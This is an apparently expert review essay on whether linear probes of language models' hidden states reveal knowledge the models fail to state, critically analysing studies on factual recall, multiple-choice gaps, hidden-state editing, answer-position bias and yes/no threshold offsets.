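In the most extreme cases, the probe ranks first an answer that the model never gave. The paper's introduction puts these cases at 9% of questions. A later section gives 7.2%, counting only questions where no sampled answer was correct in any wording, the model's probability for the dataset's answer was below 0.01, and K\* was 1. The first condition probably explains most of the difference. It excludes questions like the Volvo one, where Gemma never answered "Volvo Buses" but did answer "Volvo". The probability condition can exclude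 very little, since an answer with a probability of 0.01 has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of not appearing in 1,000 samples. The 7.2% is about one in eight of the questions on which all 1,000 attempts failed.

### What selection by the probe gains

Letting the probe choose the final answer should improve accuracy if it ranks answers better than the model's own probabilities do. The gain was small unless the researchers added the correct answer to the candidates.

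| How the answer is chosen | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1% | 18.8% | 22.7% | 21.2% |
| Majority vote | 23.7% | 19.7% | 22.6% | 22.0% |
| Highest $P(a \mid q)$ | 23.6% | 20.0% | 23.2% | 22.3% |
| Highest probe score | 25.4% | 22.0% | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, correct answer added | 34.5% | 33.9% | 27.6% | 32.0% |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.2% | 38.9% | 49.8% | 44.3% |

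Adding the correct answer to the candidates raised average accuracy from 23.7% to 32.0%. This can't be done in practice because it requires already knowing the answer, but the 8.3-point gain measures how much accuracy is lost because the model does not generate answers that the probe would have chosen.

More often, the model produced a correct answer but the probe did not select it. This happened in about 21% of the questions, since a perfect choice among the samples would have reached 44.3%. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that many of these correct answers were lucky guesses, which seems likely given 1,000 attempts.

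Gemma has the largest gap in K but gained the least from the probe, which was only half a point more accurate than $P(a \mid q)$ at selecting answers. K averages over all the pairs, including many between answers that neither score would rank first, so the gap in K can be large even when the accuracy of the final answers barely differs. The accuracy comparison also leaves out P(True), the strongest external score, so the probe's advantage over the best external method may be smaller than the table suggests.

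### Generation and verification

The difference between $P(a \mid q)$ and P(True) is an example of the generator–validator gap, in which a model gives conflicting answers when it produces an answer and when it judges one. *RankAlign* (2025) measures this gap as the correlation between the two scores over a range of candidate answers. A low correlation shows that the scores disagree, but not which of them is right. K does show which is right, because it is calculated by comparing each score with the correct answers.

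Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, offer an explanation for why models are often better at verifying facts than stating them. They fine-tuned models from four families, each in two sizes between 3 and 14 billion parameters, on invented facts, such as that a substance named Hoibalbali cures a disease named Blue Striped Axzazari. The models saw ten differently worded sentences for each fact, and the researchers tested them after every pass through the data. All the models learned to confirm a fact and reject a false version of it before they learned to state it. This gap usually disappeared with more training, but it persisted throughout in Phi-4 Mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. Further training on unrelated facts brought the gap back, because the models lost the ability to state the invented facts much faster than the ability to verify them.

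This fits the results for Llama. The questions in *Inside-Out* are mostly about obscure people and products, and a model may have seen such facts often enough to recognize them but not often enough to recall them. The same pattern appears in much stronger models. When Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 for the final scores of NBA games from around 2013, it was right half the time. When they proposed a score instead, it accepted correct scores 80% of the time and rejected incorrect ones 88% of the time. The recall and verification results are not directly comparable, because random guessing would get half of the verification questions right but almost none of the final scores.

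Davidson and colleagues found a wider generation–verification gap in the smaller, distilled versions of GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, which companies train to imitate the larger ones. *UQ* (2025) suggests the opposite for very hard questions. As models improved, their ability to validate candidate answers grew faster than their ability to generate them, though the trend was noisy. The results may differ because a model can often check a solution to a hard problem by reasoning about it, but has nothing to reason from when checking a fact such as the score of an old basketball game. Both studies compare two kinds of output, so neither measures the gap between output and hidden states.

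### Would a better external score close the gap?

The main weakness of *Inside-Out*, shared with other probing experiments, is that the probe had labeled examples and the external scores had none. The probe could not have learned the answers to the test questions from these examples, but it could have learned to detect a judgment that the P(True) prompt elicits poorly. The 40% gap therefore combines the effect of extra information in the hidden states with the benefit of training.

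A fairer comparison would train an external score on the same examples as the probe. *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs* (2024) describes a classifier that could take as inputs the model's output probabilities and the entropy at each token, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. The classifier could also use P(True). It would still be external under the definition in *Inside-Out* because it would use only token probabilities. Until someone tests such a classifier, the claim that the probe beats every external score remains unproven.

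*Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* also proposes a measure that requires no training, Hits@k, which checks whether the correct answer appears among the most probable tokens even if the model does not select it. The paper finds that it often does. A full answer can have a tiny probability even when its first token is quite likely. Gemma gave "Volvo Buses" almost no probability, but it gave "Volvo" a non-negligible one.

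Villuri and colleagues attribute a similar gap in yes/no logic questions to a badly placed threshold. That explanation does not apply here because K, like AUROC, does not depend on a threshold.

The training examples could also have given the probe a shortcut. The correct example was always the model's greedy answer and always matched the dataset's wording exactly, while the incorrect one was a high-temperature sample. The probe could have learned to give higher scores to answers the model was likely to produce, or to answers that look like properly written names. Likelihood cannot explain the extreme cases, since the probe ranked some answers first even though the model gave them a probability close to zero. The form of the answer is harder to rule out, because the correct answers added to the test also used the dataset's wording. Villuri and colleagues found that ten surface features of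 an answer predicted correctness on new data at least as well as probes did.

The answer's form probably doesn't explain the whole result, because to get a K\* of 1, the probe must also rank the correct answer above well-formed wrong answers such as "BMW". A simple control would add a wrong name in the dataset's wording, such as the author of a different book, and count how often the probe ranked it first. The 7.2% would be strong evidence of knowledge if this happened in 1% of questions, but mostly an artifact if it happened in 6%.

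Probes may also detect only features of the question that any model would represent, rather than anything specific to the model they read. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly from either its own hidden states or another model's. Across all questions, the model's own states gave no consistent advantage. But models of similar size were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so a probe could predict one model's success just by detecting the other's. On questions where the two models differed, a model's own states did better by about 5% on factual questions and gave no advantage in mathematics. The overall pattern was the same when they added Qwen3-32B.

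The experiment's probes read the hidden states at the end of the question, before any answer, so the result is weak evidence of how well a probe ranks candidate answers. This doubt also applies less to K, because a question's features are the same for all its candidates. The experiment does support the claim that hidden states contain a little model-specific information about factual recall.

### Larger models

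Gekhman and colleagues tested no model above 9 billion parameters because generating, grading and scoring so many answers takes a lot of compute. No one appears to have published a measurement of K for larger models, or one that uses a trained external score.

The closest comparison across sizes is in *LUMOS*, which covers OLMo 2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. OLMo 2's developers released the full training data, so the researchers could write multiple-choice questions about text the models had definitely seen. The table shows results for questions based on web text, with either no worked examples or five in the prompt. The non-linear classifier is the one Azaria and Mitchell designed.

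| | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated answers, no examples | 70.1% | 74.3% | 80.2% |
| Linear probe, no examples | 83.3% | 82.5% | 78.3% |
| Non-linear classifier, no examples | 83.2% | 84.4% | 86.2% |
| Stated answers, five examples | 76.0% | 75.1% | 79.9% |
| Linear probe, five examples | 81.5% | 83.6% | 85.3% |

*LUMOS* concludes that the gap narrows with scale, and it does when the prompt contains no examples. The linear probe leads by 13 points in the smallest model but trails by 2 in the largest. However, part of this change comes from the probe getting worse, and the hidden states of a 32-billion-parameter model are unlikely to contain less information about these facts than a smaller model's. The non-linear classifier's lead shrinks more slowly, from 13 points to 6. With five examples in the prompt, the leads are about 5, 8 and 5 points, which shows no clear trend.

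These results are not directly comparable with those of *Inside-Out*. A multiple-choice question supplies the correct answer, so the model never has to generate it, and the most striking cases in *Inside-Out* are failures to generate the correct answer. The probe's score and the accuracy of the answers may also be in slightly different units, in which case the changes between model sizes are more informative than the difference between the two measures at any one size.

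Indirect evidence comes from *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that used the same four relations. It tested Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can all answer with or without thinking. For each question, the study sampled up to 100 answers and estimated the chance that at least one was correct. Thinking raised this chance in every model, on both the EntityQuestions facts and a second set of difficult factual questions, and the benefit was often larger with more samples. Thinking thus brought out correct answers that the models almost never gave directly, although most of the questions needed no step-by-step reasoning.

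Some of the benefit of thinking does not depend on what the model writes. When the researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, its accuracy on EntityQuestions rose from 45.7% without thinking to 55.4%. The researchers also extracted the facts that the model had recalled while thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest in a prompt with thinking switched off, which recovered most of the improvement.

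The relative benefit of thinking was largest in Qwen3-32B, the least accurate of the three models, and the researchers take this to mean that less capable models have more hidden knowledge. This is weak evidence about size because they compared only three models, ranked them by accuracy rather than parameter count, and did not use a probe. Dividing by each model's accuracy without thinking also inflates the relative benefit for weaker models.

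Thinking matters more for what counts as external knowledge. *Inside-Out* told its models to return only the answer, so all 1,000 samples were immediate replies. Some answers that never appeared might have appeared if the models had first written down related facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), which judges models by their output alone, reports that thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models designed for thinking had encoded but could not recall directly.

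## Multiple-choice questions where a probe beats the model's own choice

A model can choose a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question while a probe on its hidden states picks the right one. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2026) measures this gap on 11 benchmarks, then edits the hidden states to change the models' choices.

### Two probes on one hidden state

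Each prompt ended with the start of an answer, such as "The correct answer is (", so the model's next token was the symbol of its chosen option. Park and colleagues saved the hidden state $h$ of the last prompt token at every layer and trained two linear probes on it. The knowledge probe learned to predict the correct option. The prediction probe learned to predict the option that the model would choose with greedy decoding. Each gives one score per option:

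$$z_{know} = W_{know}^\top h + b_{know}, \qquad z_{pred} = W_{pred}^\top h + b_{pred}$$

The option with the highest score is the probe's verdict. Only the training labels differ between the two.

On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, the knowledge probe's accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B passes the model's own accuracy of 56.7% in the middle layers and then levels off. The prediction probe lags behind in the earlier layers and then improves abruptly. Its late success is expected because the model computes its choice from the final layer's hidden state. The knowledge probe does not get worse in these late layers, so it can still read the correct option while the prediction probe reads the model's choice, even when the two differ.

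For their main results, Park and colleagues considered only layers where the prediction probe was at least 85% accurate on validation questions, and chose the layer with the best knowledge probe. That knowledge probe was 76.3% accurate on new TruthfulQA questions, a gap of 19.6 points.

### Where the gap is large

The table gives each model's accuracy and the gap in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B | Gap | Qwen2.5-7B | Gap |
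|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ-Age (social bias) | 59.9% | 29.3 | 83.2% | 9.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 56.7% | 19.6 | 58.8% | 21.3 |
| BBQ-Religion (social bias) | 67.6% | 10.6 | 79.6% | 0.7 |
| BBH-Algorithmic (logic puzzles) | 45.1% | 5.5 | 51.0% | 4.4 |
| GSM8k (arithmetic word problems) | 32.6% | 4.1 | 47.8% | 2.5 |
| BBH-NLP (language and common sense) | 59.6% | 3.9 | 61.1% | 5.1 |
| MMLU humanities (exam questions) | 58.6% | 3.4 | 59.9% | 2.6 |
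| MMLU STEM | 54.7% | 0.2 | 65.2% | 0.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 85.0% | 0.2 | 90.9% | 0.0 |
| PubMedQA (biomedical research) | 75.7% | 0.0 | 72.3% | −0.3 |
| MMLU social sciences | 74.0% | −0.6 | 78.8% | 0.2 |

On most of the knowledge benchmarks, the probe has little or no advantage over the model's own choice. This fits the idea that the hidden facts in *Inside-Out* are mostly ones the model fails to recall, although the probes in *LUMOS* mostly did beat the model's own choices on multiple-choice questions about facts.

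Park and colleagues suggest that models tend to choose a definite answer even when they should abstain. "Undetermined" is correct for about half of the BBQ questions. Llama chose it in 13% to 27% of cases, while the probes chose it in 38% to 51%. But the BBQ-Age probe was trained on 8,832 labeled prompts and could learn from them how often "undetermined" is correct. Llama had no labeled prompts to learn this from, which may explain some of the 29-point gap.

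TruthfulQA has a similar weakness, because its true and false answers are worded differently. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It scored 83% on a newer, two-option version of TruthfulQA, where guessing gives 50%, but only 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) reached 68.9% on the two-option version using just six simple features of the answer text, mainly the number of negations.

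Park and colleagues used four options, so these scores are not directly comparable with theirs. The original TruthfulQA answers, from which they drew their options, also allow shortcuts, such as picking the odd one out. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* (2025) reports that models did not seem to exploit such cues much in the TruthfulQA developers' tests of 2021 and 2022. A trained probe might exploit them, which would inflate the gap. A classifier trained on the text of the options alone would show by how much, but Park and colleagues did not include one.

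### Six models on the same benchmark

TruthfulQA is also where Park and colleagues compared the most models. The last column gives the accuracy after the edit described in the next part is applied at one layer.

| Model | Own choice | Probe | Gap | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 40.7% | 69.5% | 28.8 | 58.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.7% | 76.3% | 19.6 | 70.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 80.1% | 21.3 | 64.2% |
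| Qwen3-4B | 56.5% | 78.7% | 22.2 | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.6% | 85.8% | 14.2 | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.5% | 89.1% | 9.6 | 84.0% |

Within the Qwen3 family, the absolute gap falls from 22.2 to 9.6 points as the model grows from 4 to 32 billion parameters, and the relative gap falls from 39% to 12%. This is fairly clean evidence of narrowing, because the questions and the method stay the same. But larger models also make fewer errors. The gap equals 51% of the 4B model's errors, 50% of the 14B model's and 47% of the 32B model's, so following the probe would have cut the error rate by about half at every size.

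On GSM8k, the probe falls further behind the model's own choice as the Qwen3 models grow. It trails the 4B model by 0.4 points and the 14B model by 6.9 (56.6% against 63.5%). The 14B model's hidden states still contain enough information to score about 63.5%, because a probe that copied the model's choice would have done so. The probe's accuracy is therefore a loose lower bound on what the hidden states contain.

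### Editing the hidden state

Park and colleagues attribute the gap to geometry. Each probe's weights define a set of directions, and on three benchmarks where the probe and the model often disagree, the two probes' directions are nearly at right angles in the late layers. Across eight benchmarks, the angle increased almost perfectly with disagreement in Llama (a rank correlation of 0.976), but in Qwen2.5 the correlation was 0.619 and not statistically significant. I would expect some correlation whatever caused the errors, because probes trained on more similar labels learn more similar weights.

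The intervention is called KAPPA (Knowledge-Aligned Prediction through Projection-based Adjustment). It makes the smallest change to the hidden state that gives the prediction probe the scores of the knowledge probe, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + W_{pred}\,(W_{pred}^\top W_{pred})^{-1}\,(\alpha z_{know} - z_{pred})$$

Suppose the prediction probe scores four options 3, 1, 0 and 0, so the model is about to choose the first, while the knowledge probe scores them 1, 2, 0 and 0. With $\alpha = 1$, the edit has to change the prediction scores by −2, +1, 0 and 0. The matrix in front of the bracket converts these changes into the smallest shift of $h$ that produces them, which leaves the part of $h$ at right angles to the prediction directions unchanged. The prediction probe now scores the options 1, 2, 0 and 0, so the edited state favors the second, and the model's remaining layers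 run on that state. KAPPA repeats the edit for every token the model generates, at one, three or six consecutive layers.

The main experiments used $\alpha = 30$ for one layer and $\alpha = 10$ for several. With $\alpha = 30$, the target in this example would be 30, 60, 0 and 0, a strong push toward the probe's answer that goes well beyond realignment.

Editing six layers raised Llama's accuracy from 56.7% to 73.5% on TruthfulQA and from 59.9% to 76.8% on BBQ-Age. Qwen2.5 gained only 5.3 points on TruthfulQA, a quarter of its gap. The single-layer edit in the table above, with $\alpha = 80$, recovered between 22% and 69% of the gap, depending on the model. Where there was no gap to recover, the edit could lower accuracy. Llama fell from 74.0% to 70.5% on MMLU social sciences with six layers edited.

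Probes trained on one benchmark mostly did not help on another, except between some similar tasks. Probes trained on TruthfulQA raised the agreement between Llama's choices and the knowledge probe by 5.7 points on BBQ-Age, and probes trained on BBH-NLP raised it by 4.8 points on GSM8k.

The edit carried over weakly to free-form answers. Park and colleagues removed the options, applied the multiple-choice probes to Qwen2.5-7B at every token, and had GPT-4o-mini grade the replies. Accuracy rose from 41.7% to 44.2% on TruthfulQA, hardly moved on BBQ-Age (89.7% to 89.9%) and fell on GSM8k (91.6% to 90.7%). TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, so the gain there is about 20 answers at most. Accuracy on GSM8k depends heavily on the format. The same model gets 47.8% when it must name an option at once, presumably because it cannot write out its working, and the knowledge probe's 50.3% is also far below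 the model's free-form accuracy.

### What the recovered answers prove

KAPPA's success shows that the prediction directions affect the output, since moving the hidden state along them changes the model's choice. It is weaker evidence that the model had the right answer, because the edit takes its target from a probe trained on labeled examples. The same edit could presumably make the model choose whatever option another classifier picked.

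The result for Qwen3-14B on GSM8k comes close to testing this. The probe was less accurate than the model, and the single-layer edit lowered the model's accuracy from 63.5% to 53.0%. KAPPA passes on the probe's answer whether it is right or wrong. When accuracy rises, the hidden state must have held information that a trained linear readout could use to pick the right option, but the probe's accuracy on new questions had already shown this.

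For comparison, Park and colleagues also ran a simpler method, contrastive activation addition, which gives better evidence on this point. It takes the average difference between the hidden states after a correct option and after an incorrect one, and adds that fixed vector to the model's hidden states. This raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by 12.1 points for Mistral, 5.6 for Llama and 2 to 4 for three Qwen models. Because the vector is the same for every question, it cannot contain the answer to any of them, so the information that separates right options from wrong ones must have come from the model. By this measure, a good part of Mistral's gap reflects knowledge the model failed to use, but the evidence is weaker for the Qwen models.

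### Classifying requests before answering them

*Structured but Silent*, by Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), compares a probe with the model's own choice on what a user's request requires, rather than on whether an answer is true. They labeled requests for three yes-or-no properties: whether the request needs outside information, whether it needs a calculation or comparison, and whether it asks for a change in the world, such as a booking. "What is Cristiano Ronaldo's current club?" has the first property but not the other two.

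Choo and colleagues trained a linear probe for each property on 1,600 requests, using the hidden state of the final prompt token. They also gave each model written definitions and four labeled examples and asked it to state the three labels. The table shows how often each method got all three labels right on 920 new requests. Random guessing would do so 12.5% of the time.

| Model | Probes | Stated labels | Gap |
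|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.0% | 68.0% | 26.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.5% | 59.7% | 32.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.8% | 69.5% | 25.3 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 92.5% | 54.3% | 38.2 |

Unlike Park and colleagues, they also trained classifiers on the text alone, using the same 1,600 requests. One that counted words and word pairs scored 83.3%, one that also counted fragments of words scored 86.0%, and one that used sentence embeddings (vectors from a separate text model) scored 84.1%. All three beat every model's stated labels. In Llama, a text classifier can therefore gain 18 of the 26 points without looking inside the model, by learning from examples how the researchers apply their labels. The probes beat the best text classifier by 6.5 to 8.8 points.

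That smaller lead probably reflects more than wording. On 220 requests written to mislead, such as one that quotes a report titled "Current Stock" but also supplies the figure it asks for, the probes got all three labels right 58% to 62% of the time, compared with 36% to 39% for the text classifiers. Choo and colleagues do not report the models' stated labels for these requests, so the gap between the probes and the models' own answers is unknown here. They also did not test whether the models use the probed information to choose a tool.

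### Favorite letters and positions

A model that tends to answer "A" regardless of the options will lose accuracy, and a probe trained on balanced data can learn to correct for this bias. The bias would then explain the gap without assuming a deeper split between what the model knows and what it chooses.

Such habits are well documented. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) separated a preference for certain letters from a preference for certain positions. Shuffling the letters changed the bias little, but removing them reduced it notably, which suggests the letters are a main cause. The remaining bias varied between models and tasks. *Unveiling Selection Biases* (2024) found that most models favored B or C, whereas in *SCOPE* (2025) the ChatGPT and LLaMA models most often chose the first of four options and Claude 3 Haiku preferred the last.

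Park and colleagues tried 32 prompt formats, with options marked by letters, numbers or Roman numerals, and kept the one that gave the most balanced choices on validation questions. They also presented each question with its options in several orders, so that every position was correct equally often. Adjusting the decision threshold works for yes/no logic questions. The multiple-choice counterpart, adding a separate constant to each option's score, should recover little accuracy if a model already chooses all positions about equally often.

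The benchmarks without a gap are stronger evidence. Llama is about as accurate on MMLU STEM (54.7%) as on TruthfulQA (56.7%), and both have four options, but the gap is 0.2 points on MMLU STEM and 19.6 points on TruthfulQA. A general preference for a letter or position should have lowered accuracy on both, so it is unlikely to explain most of the TruthfulQA gap. A preference that varies with the question could still explain some of it. Averaging each model's option probabilities over the different option orders would cancel most of that effect, and Park and colleagues already had the prompts to do this.

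*Structured but Silent* has no comparable control. Choo and colleagues used one prompt with fixed label letters and the same four examples. Three of the four examples are labeled as needing outside information, while the labels for the other two properties are split evenly. In Llama, the gap is also largest for outside information, at 18.5 points, compared with 8.5 for calculation and 1.2 for changes in the world. The uneven examples may have biased the model toward one label, or the need for outside information may be harder to judge from a written definition. Rerunning the prompt with balanced examples and swapped letters would help distinguish these explanations.

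## Logical verification in models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters

A bias toward one answer is easier to isolate when a model can only answer YES or NO. Villuri and colleagues gave such a task to Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and compared a probe, the output logits and the written answer on the same 1,200 trials. In the smallest model, most of the gap between the probe and the written answer came from a badly placed threshold. In the two larger models, the logits ranked the conclusions almost as well as the probe.

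### Valid conclusions and single-edit false ones

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write the 30 proof structures of 8 to 16 steps used in *The Geometry of Reasoning* and restate each one in the 20 subject areas. One proof about the weather starts from five premises. If moisture converges over the city, thunderclouds develop, and if thunderclouds develop, heavy rain occurs. Wherever a cold front passes, temperatures drop. Moisture is converging over the city, and a cold front is passing the airport. It follows that heavy rain occurs and temperatures drop at the airport. The finance version has the same structure but is about a bank loan and a Treasury bond.

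Villuri and colleagues used each of the 600 proofs twice, once with its true conclusion and once with a false one. A language model wrote the false conclusions by making a single edit to each true one. In 527 cases the edit reversed a claim, which in the weather example could give "temperatures do not drop at the airport". Another 46 edits replaced one thing with another from the premises. The last 27 swapped two parts of the sentence. For example, "the application builds successfully and CI marks the module as tested" became a claim that the module builds and the application passes. In 24 of those 27, the false conclusion has exactly the same words as the true one.

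The probe's AUROC was at least 0.90 on every held-out structure. The researchers chose the layer using only the training structures. In the 0.6B model, probes on the first few layers scored at most 0.60, and the score rose to about 0.95 by layer 16. A signal that came straight from the wording would probably appear earlier.

Wording still accounts for part of the result. A score based on the words that a conclusion shares with its premises reached 0.759. A probe on the model's hidden states scored 0.962 with the premises and still scored 0.817 without them, because many false conclusions sound implausible by themselves. The cleanest test used 46 additional false conclusions that swap who does what to whom. On these, the probe scored only 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. The model must therefore compute something about whether the conclusion follows, though the overall score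 of 0.964 overstates how much.

### From hidden state to logit margin to answer

The logit margin is a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's final hidden state $h_L$:

$$m = u \cdot h_L$$

Here $u$ is the model's stored vector for YES minus its stored vector for NO. Taking the dot product with $u$ reduces thousands of numbers to one, and the YES/NO answer then keeps only the sign of that number. Either step can lose information about whether the conclusion is valid, but neither can add any.

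If a model's answers are no better than chance, comparing the AUROC of the margin with that of the probe gives three possible diagnoses.

| Diagnosis | Margin | Probe | What could repair the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced threshold | high | high | shifting the margin by one number |
| Readout misses the information | near 0.5 | high | access to the hidden states |
| No information found | near 0.5 | near 0.5 | nothing at this stage |

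A real model can have more than one of these problems. A linear probe can miss information that the model stores in a nonlinear form, so the third diagnosis is only about what this kind of probe can find.

Some information is normally lost before the margin. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, asked models that process both images and text whether a picture contained, for example, a blue sphere. The hidden states contained nearly all the information about the scene, including the number of other objects. The logits for "Yes" and "No" mainly carried information that affects the answer, such as how noisy the picture was. Only the loss of information relevant to the question contributes to the gap, so discarding the number of background objects does no harm when the question is about the sphere.

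### The gap at three sizes

Villuri and colleagues measured the written answers in two ways. In a forced choice, the model can output only YES or NO. In free-form generation, it can write anything, and a reply that contains neither word counts as wrong. Each gap in this table is the probe's score minus the output's score in that row.

| | 0.6B | Gap | 4B | Gap | 8B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
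| Probe (AUROC) | 0.964 | | 0.989 | | 0.989 | |
| Logit margin (AUROC) | 0.887 | 0.076 | 0.979 | 0.010 | 0.980 | 0.008 |
| Forced choice (accuracy) | 0.500 | 0.464 | 0.923 | 0.066 | 0.943 | 0.046 |
| Free-form (accuracy) | 0.500 | 0.464 | 0.932 | 0.057 | 0.848 | 0.141 |

The gaps for the margin use unrounded scores, so they can differ by 0.001 from the figures shown. We can subtract an accuracy from an AUROC here because half the conclusions are valid, which makes the accuracy of the verdicts equal to their AUROC. AUROC is the average score over all pairs of one valid and one invalid conclusion. Two right verdicts put a pair in the correct order and score 1, one right verdict produces a tie and scores ½, and two wrong verdicts reverse the order and score 0. Each score equals the share of the pair's verdicts that are right.

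With the margin as the output, the gap shrinks from 0.076 in the 0.6B model to 0.010 in the 4B model. The further drop to 0.008 at 8B is too small to interpret, since the 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.001 to 0.019 at 4B and from just above zero to 0.019 at 8B. Both scores are close to 1 at these two sizes, which leaves little room for a gap. As a share of the pairs that the margin ranks incorrectly, the gap falls from about 67% at 0.6B to 48% at 4B and 40% at 8B, but the 8B figure could be anywhere from almost 0% to 95%.

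With free-form replies as the output, the gap widens from 0.057 to 0.141 between 4B and 8B, mostly because the 8B model wrote neither YES nor NO in 113 of its 1,200 replies. When it did answer, it was right 93.7% of the time, about the same as the 4B model. Villuri and colleagues attribute the missing answers to the model drifting away from the instruction. They report that reading the margin with a fitted threshold restores accuracy to 94.2%, but the forced choice reaches 94.3% with the ordinary threshold of zero. The improvement at 8B therefore comes entirely from ignoring the free text, not from fitting the threshold.

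The probe can still correct some of the larger models' mistakes. The 4B model answered 82 trials incorrectly, and the probe got 52 of them right. But the probe must also have gotten about 30 trials wrong that the model had answered correctly, because its overall accuracy was 95.0% against the model's 93.2%, a net gain of only about 22 trials. The probe was also trained on 1,160 labeled trials, while the margin used none, and that training alone could account for an AUROC advantage of 0.01.

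Comparisons across sizes are also less reliable because the probe read the answer token in the 0.6B model but the last token of the prompt in the other two. Factors other than size affect the gap too. In Phi-3.5-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, the probe reached 0.990 and the margin 0.963, a gap nearly three times that of Qwen3-4B.

### An offset of 4.6 standard deviations

The 0.6B model's margin was above zero on every trial, so it always answered YES. The mean margin was 4.6 times the standard deviation across trials. Valid conclusions still tended to have higher margins than invalid ones.

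Villuri and colleagues therefore replaced the rule $m > 0$ with $m > \tau$. They chose $\tau$ on 29 structures and tested it on the remaining one, and the best value was about 2.93 every time. A logit margin is the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities, so the new rule accepts a conclusion only if YES is at least about 19 times as probable as NO ($e^{2.93} \approx 18.7$). Changing the threshold raised accuracy from 50.0% to 81.0%.

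The remaining errors come from overlap between the two groups of margins. Their averages are $d' = 1.72$ standard deviations apart, this time measured within each group. For two bell curves of equal width, with $\Phi$ as the cumulative normal distribution,

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.888, \qquad \text{best accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{2}\right) \approx 80.5\%$$

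Both values almost match the measured ones, so the fitted threshold recovers about as much as the margin allows. The probe's direction separates the groups by 2.28 standard deviations, and the model's own readout direction achieves 75% of that. In the 4B model, both directions separate the groups by 3.74 standard deviations, so realigning them, as Park and colleagues tried on multiple-choice questions, would correct nothing.

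The repair does not need labels. Placing the threshold at the median margin, which assumes that half the conclusions are valid, also gave 81.0% accuracy. However, the repair depends on how the question is worded. A threshold fitted to one wording gave 77% to 83% accuracy on wordings with a similar offset, but only 63% to 75% where the offset differed by two standard deviations.

Researchers corrected biases of this kind well before anyone linked them to hidden knowledge. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) estimates a model's preference for certain answer words by giving it an input without content, such as "N/A". In one example, the model gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. *RBCorr* (2026) corrects yes/no bias from output probabilities. On the logic task, the "N/A" approach raised accuracy only to 55.9%, and its estimate of the offset varied by two standard deviations across placeholders.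 The offset seems to arise only when the input contains actual premises.

Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect as the fitted threshold. The average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.9%. The examples reordered some conclusions (the rank correlation between the old and new margins was 0.79), but they mostly corrected the threshold and hardly improved the ranking, with AUROC rising from 0.880 to 0.893 on the same 1,120 trials. Letting the model think for up to 2,048 tokens before answering raised accuracy further, to 90.2%. This is well above what any threshold on the original margin could give, which suggests that thinking added new computation.

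Villuri and colleagues then varied the wording of the question, the answer words and the order of the options in five models from three families. Across 90 combinations with meaningful answer words, accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew (rank correlation −0.93) and was at chance beyond about two standard deviations. Some relationship is inevitable, because the threshold determines the answers. The stronger evidence is that, within each model, the margin's AUROC varied two to eight times less than accuracy did. Rewording the prompt shifted the center of the margins much more than it changed their order.

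The remaining 30 combinations used arbitrary letters, such as B for a conclusion that follows and A for one that doesn't. With one order of the options, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03, so it ranked nearly every pair backwards. None of the three diagnoses covers this case. The margin still separates valid from invalid conclusions, but with the letters reversed, so moving the threshold leaves accuracy at about 50%.

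The base version of the 0.6B model already has an offset of 2.6 standard deviations, so the offset does not originate in the later training that makes models follow instructions and match human preferences. The base 4B model is almost centered, at −0.2. It is unclear whether the later training made the small model's offset worse, because the prompt formats differed between the two versions.

### A maze without wording cues

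Because false conclusions in the logic task often sound implausible, the researchers built a second task in which a claim's truth can't be judged from the claim alone. An ant starts at the origin and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two units up. The model must judge whether a claim about the ant's final position is true. Each false position is the correct endpoint of another path with the same number of moves, so true and false claims contain the same positions overall. A probe that saw only the claim scored 0.500.

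The 0.6B model again answered YES on every trial. For paths of four to six moves, the margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581, even with 1,600 trials. There was almost no verdict for the probe to find. This result is reassuring because it shows that the method does not find hidden knowledge everywhere.

For paths of two or three moves, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704. The margin's lead over the chance level of 0.5 was therefore 0.087, or 43% of the probe's 0.204 lead. Villuri and colleagues treat this as a smaller version of the logic result, although the same calculation gives 83% in the logic task. On the task with the fewest surface cues, more than half of the signal is lost before it reaches the margin. This fits the second diagnosis, a readout that misses the information, better than the paper's general claim that most hidden knowledge is already in the logits.

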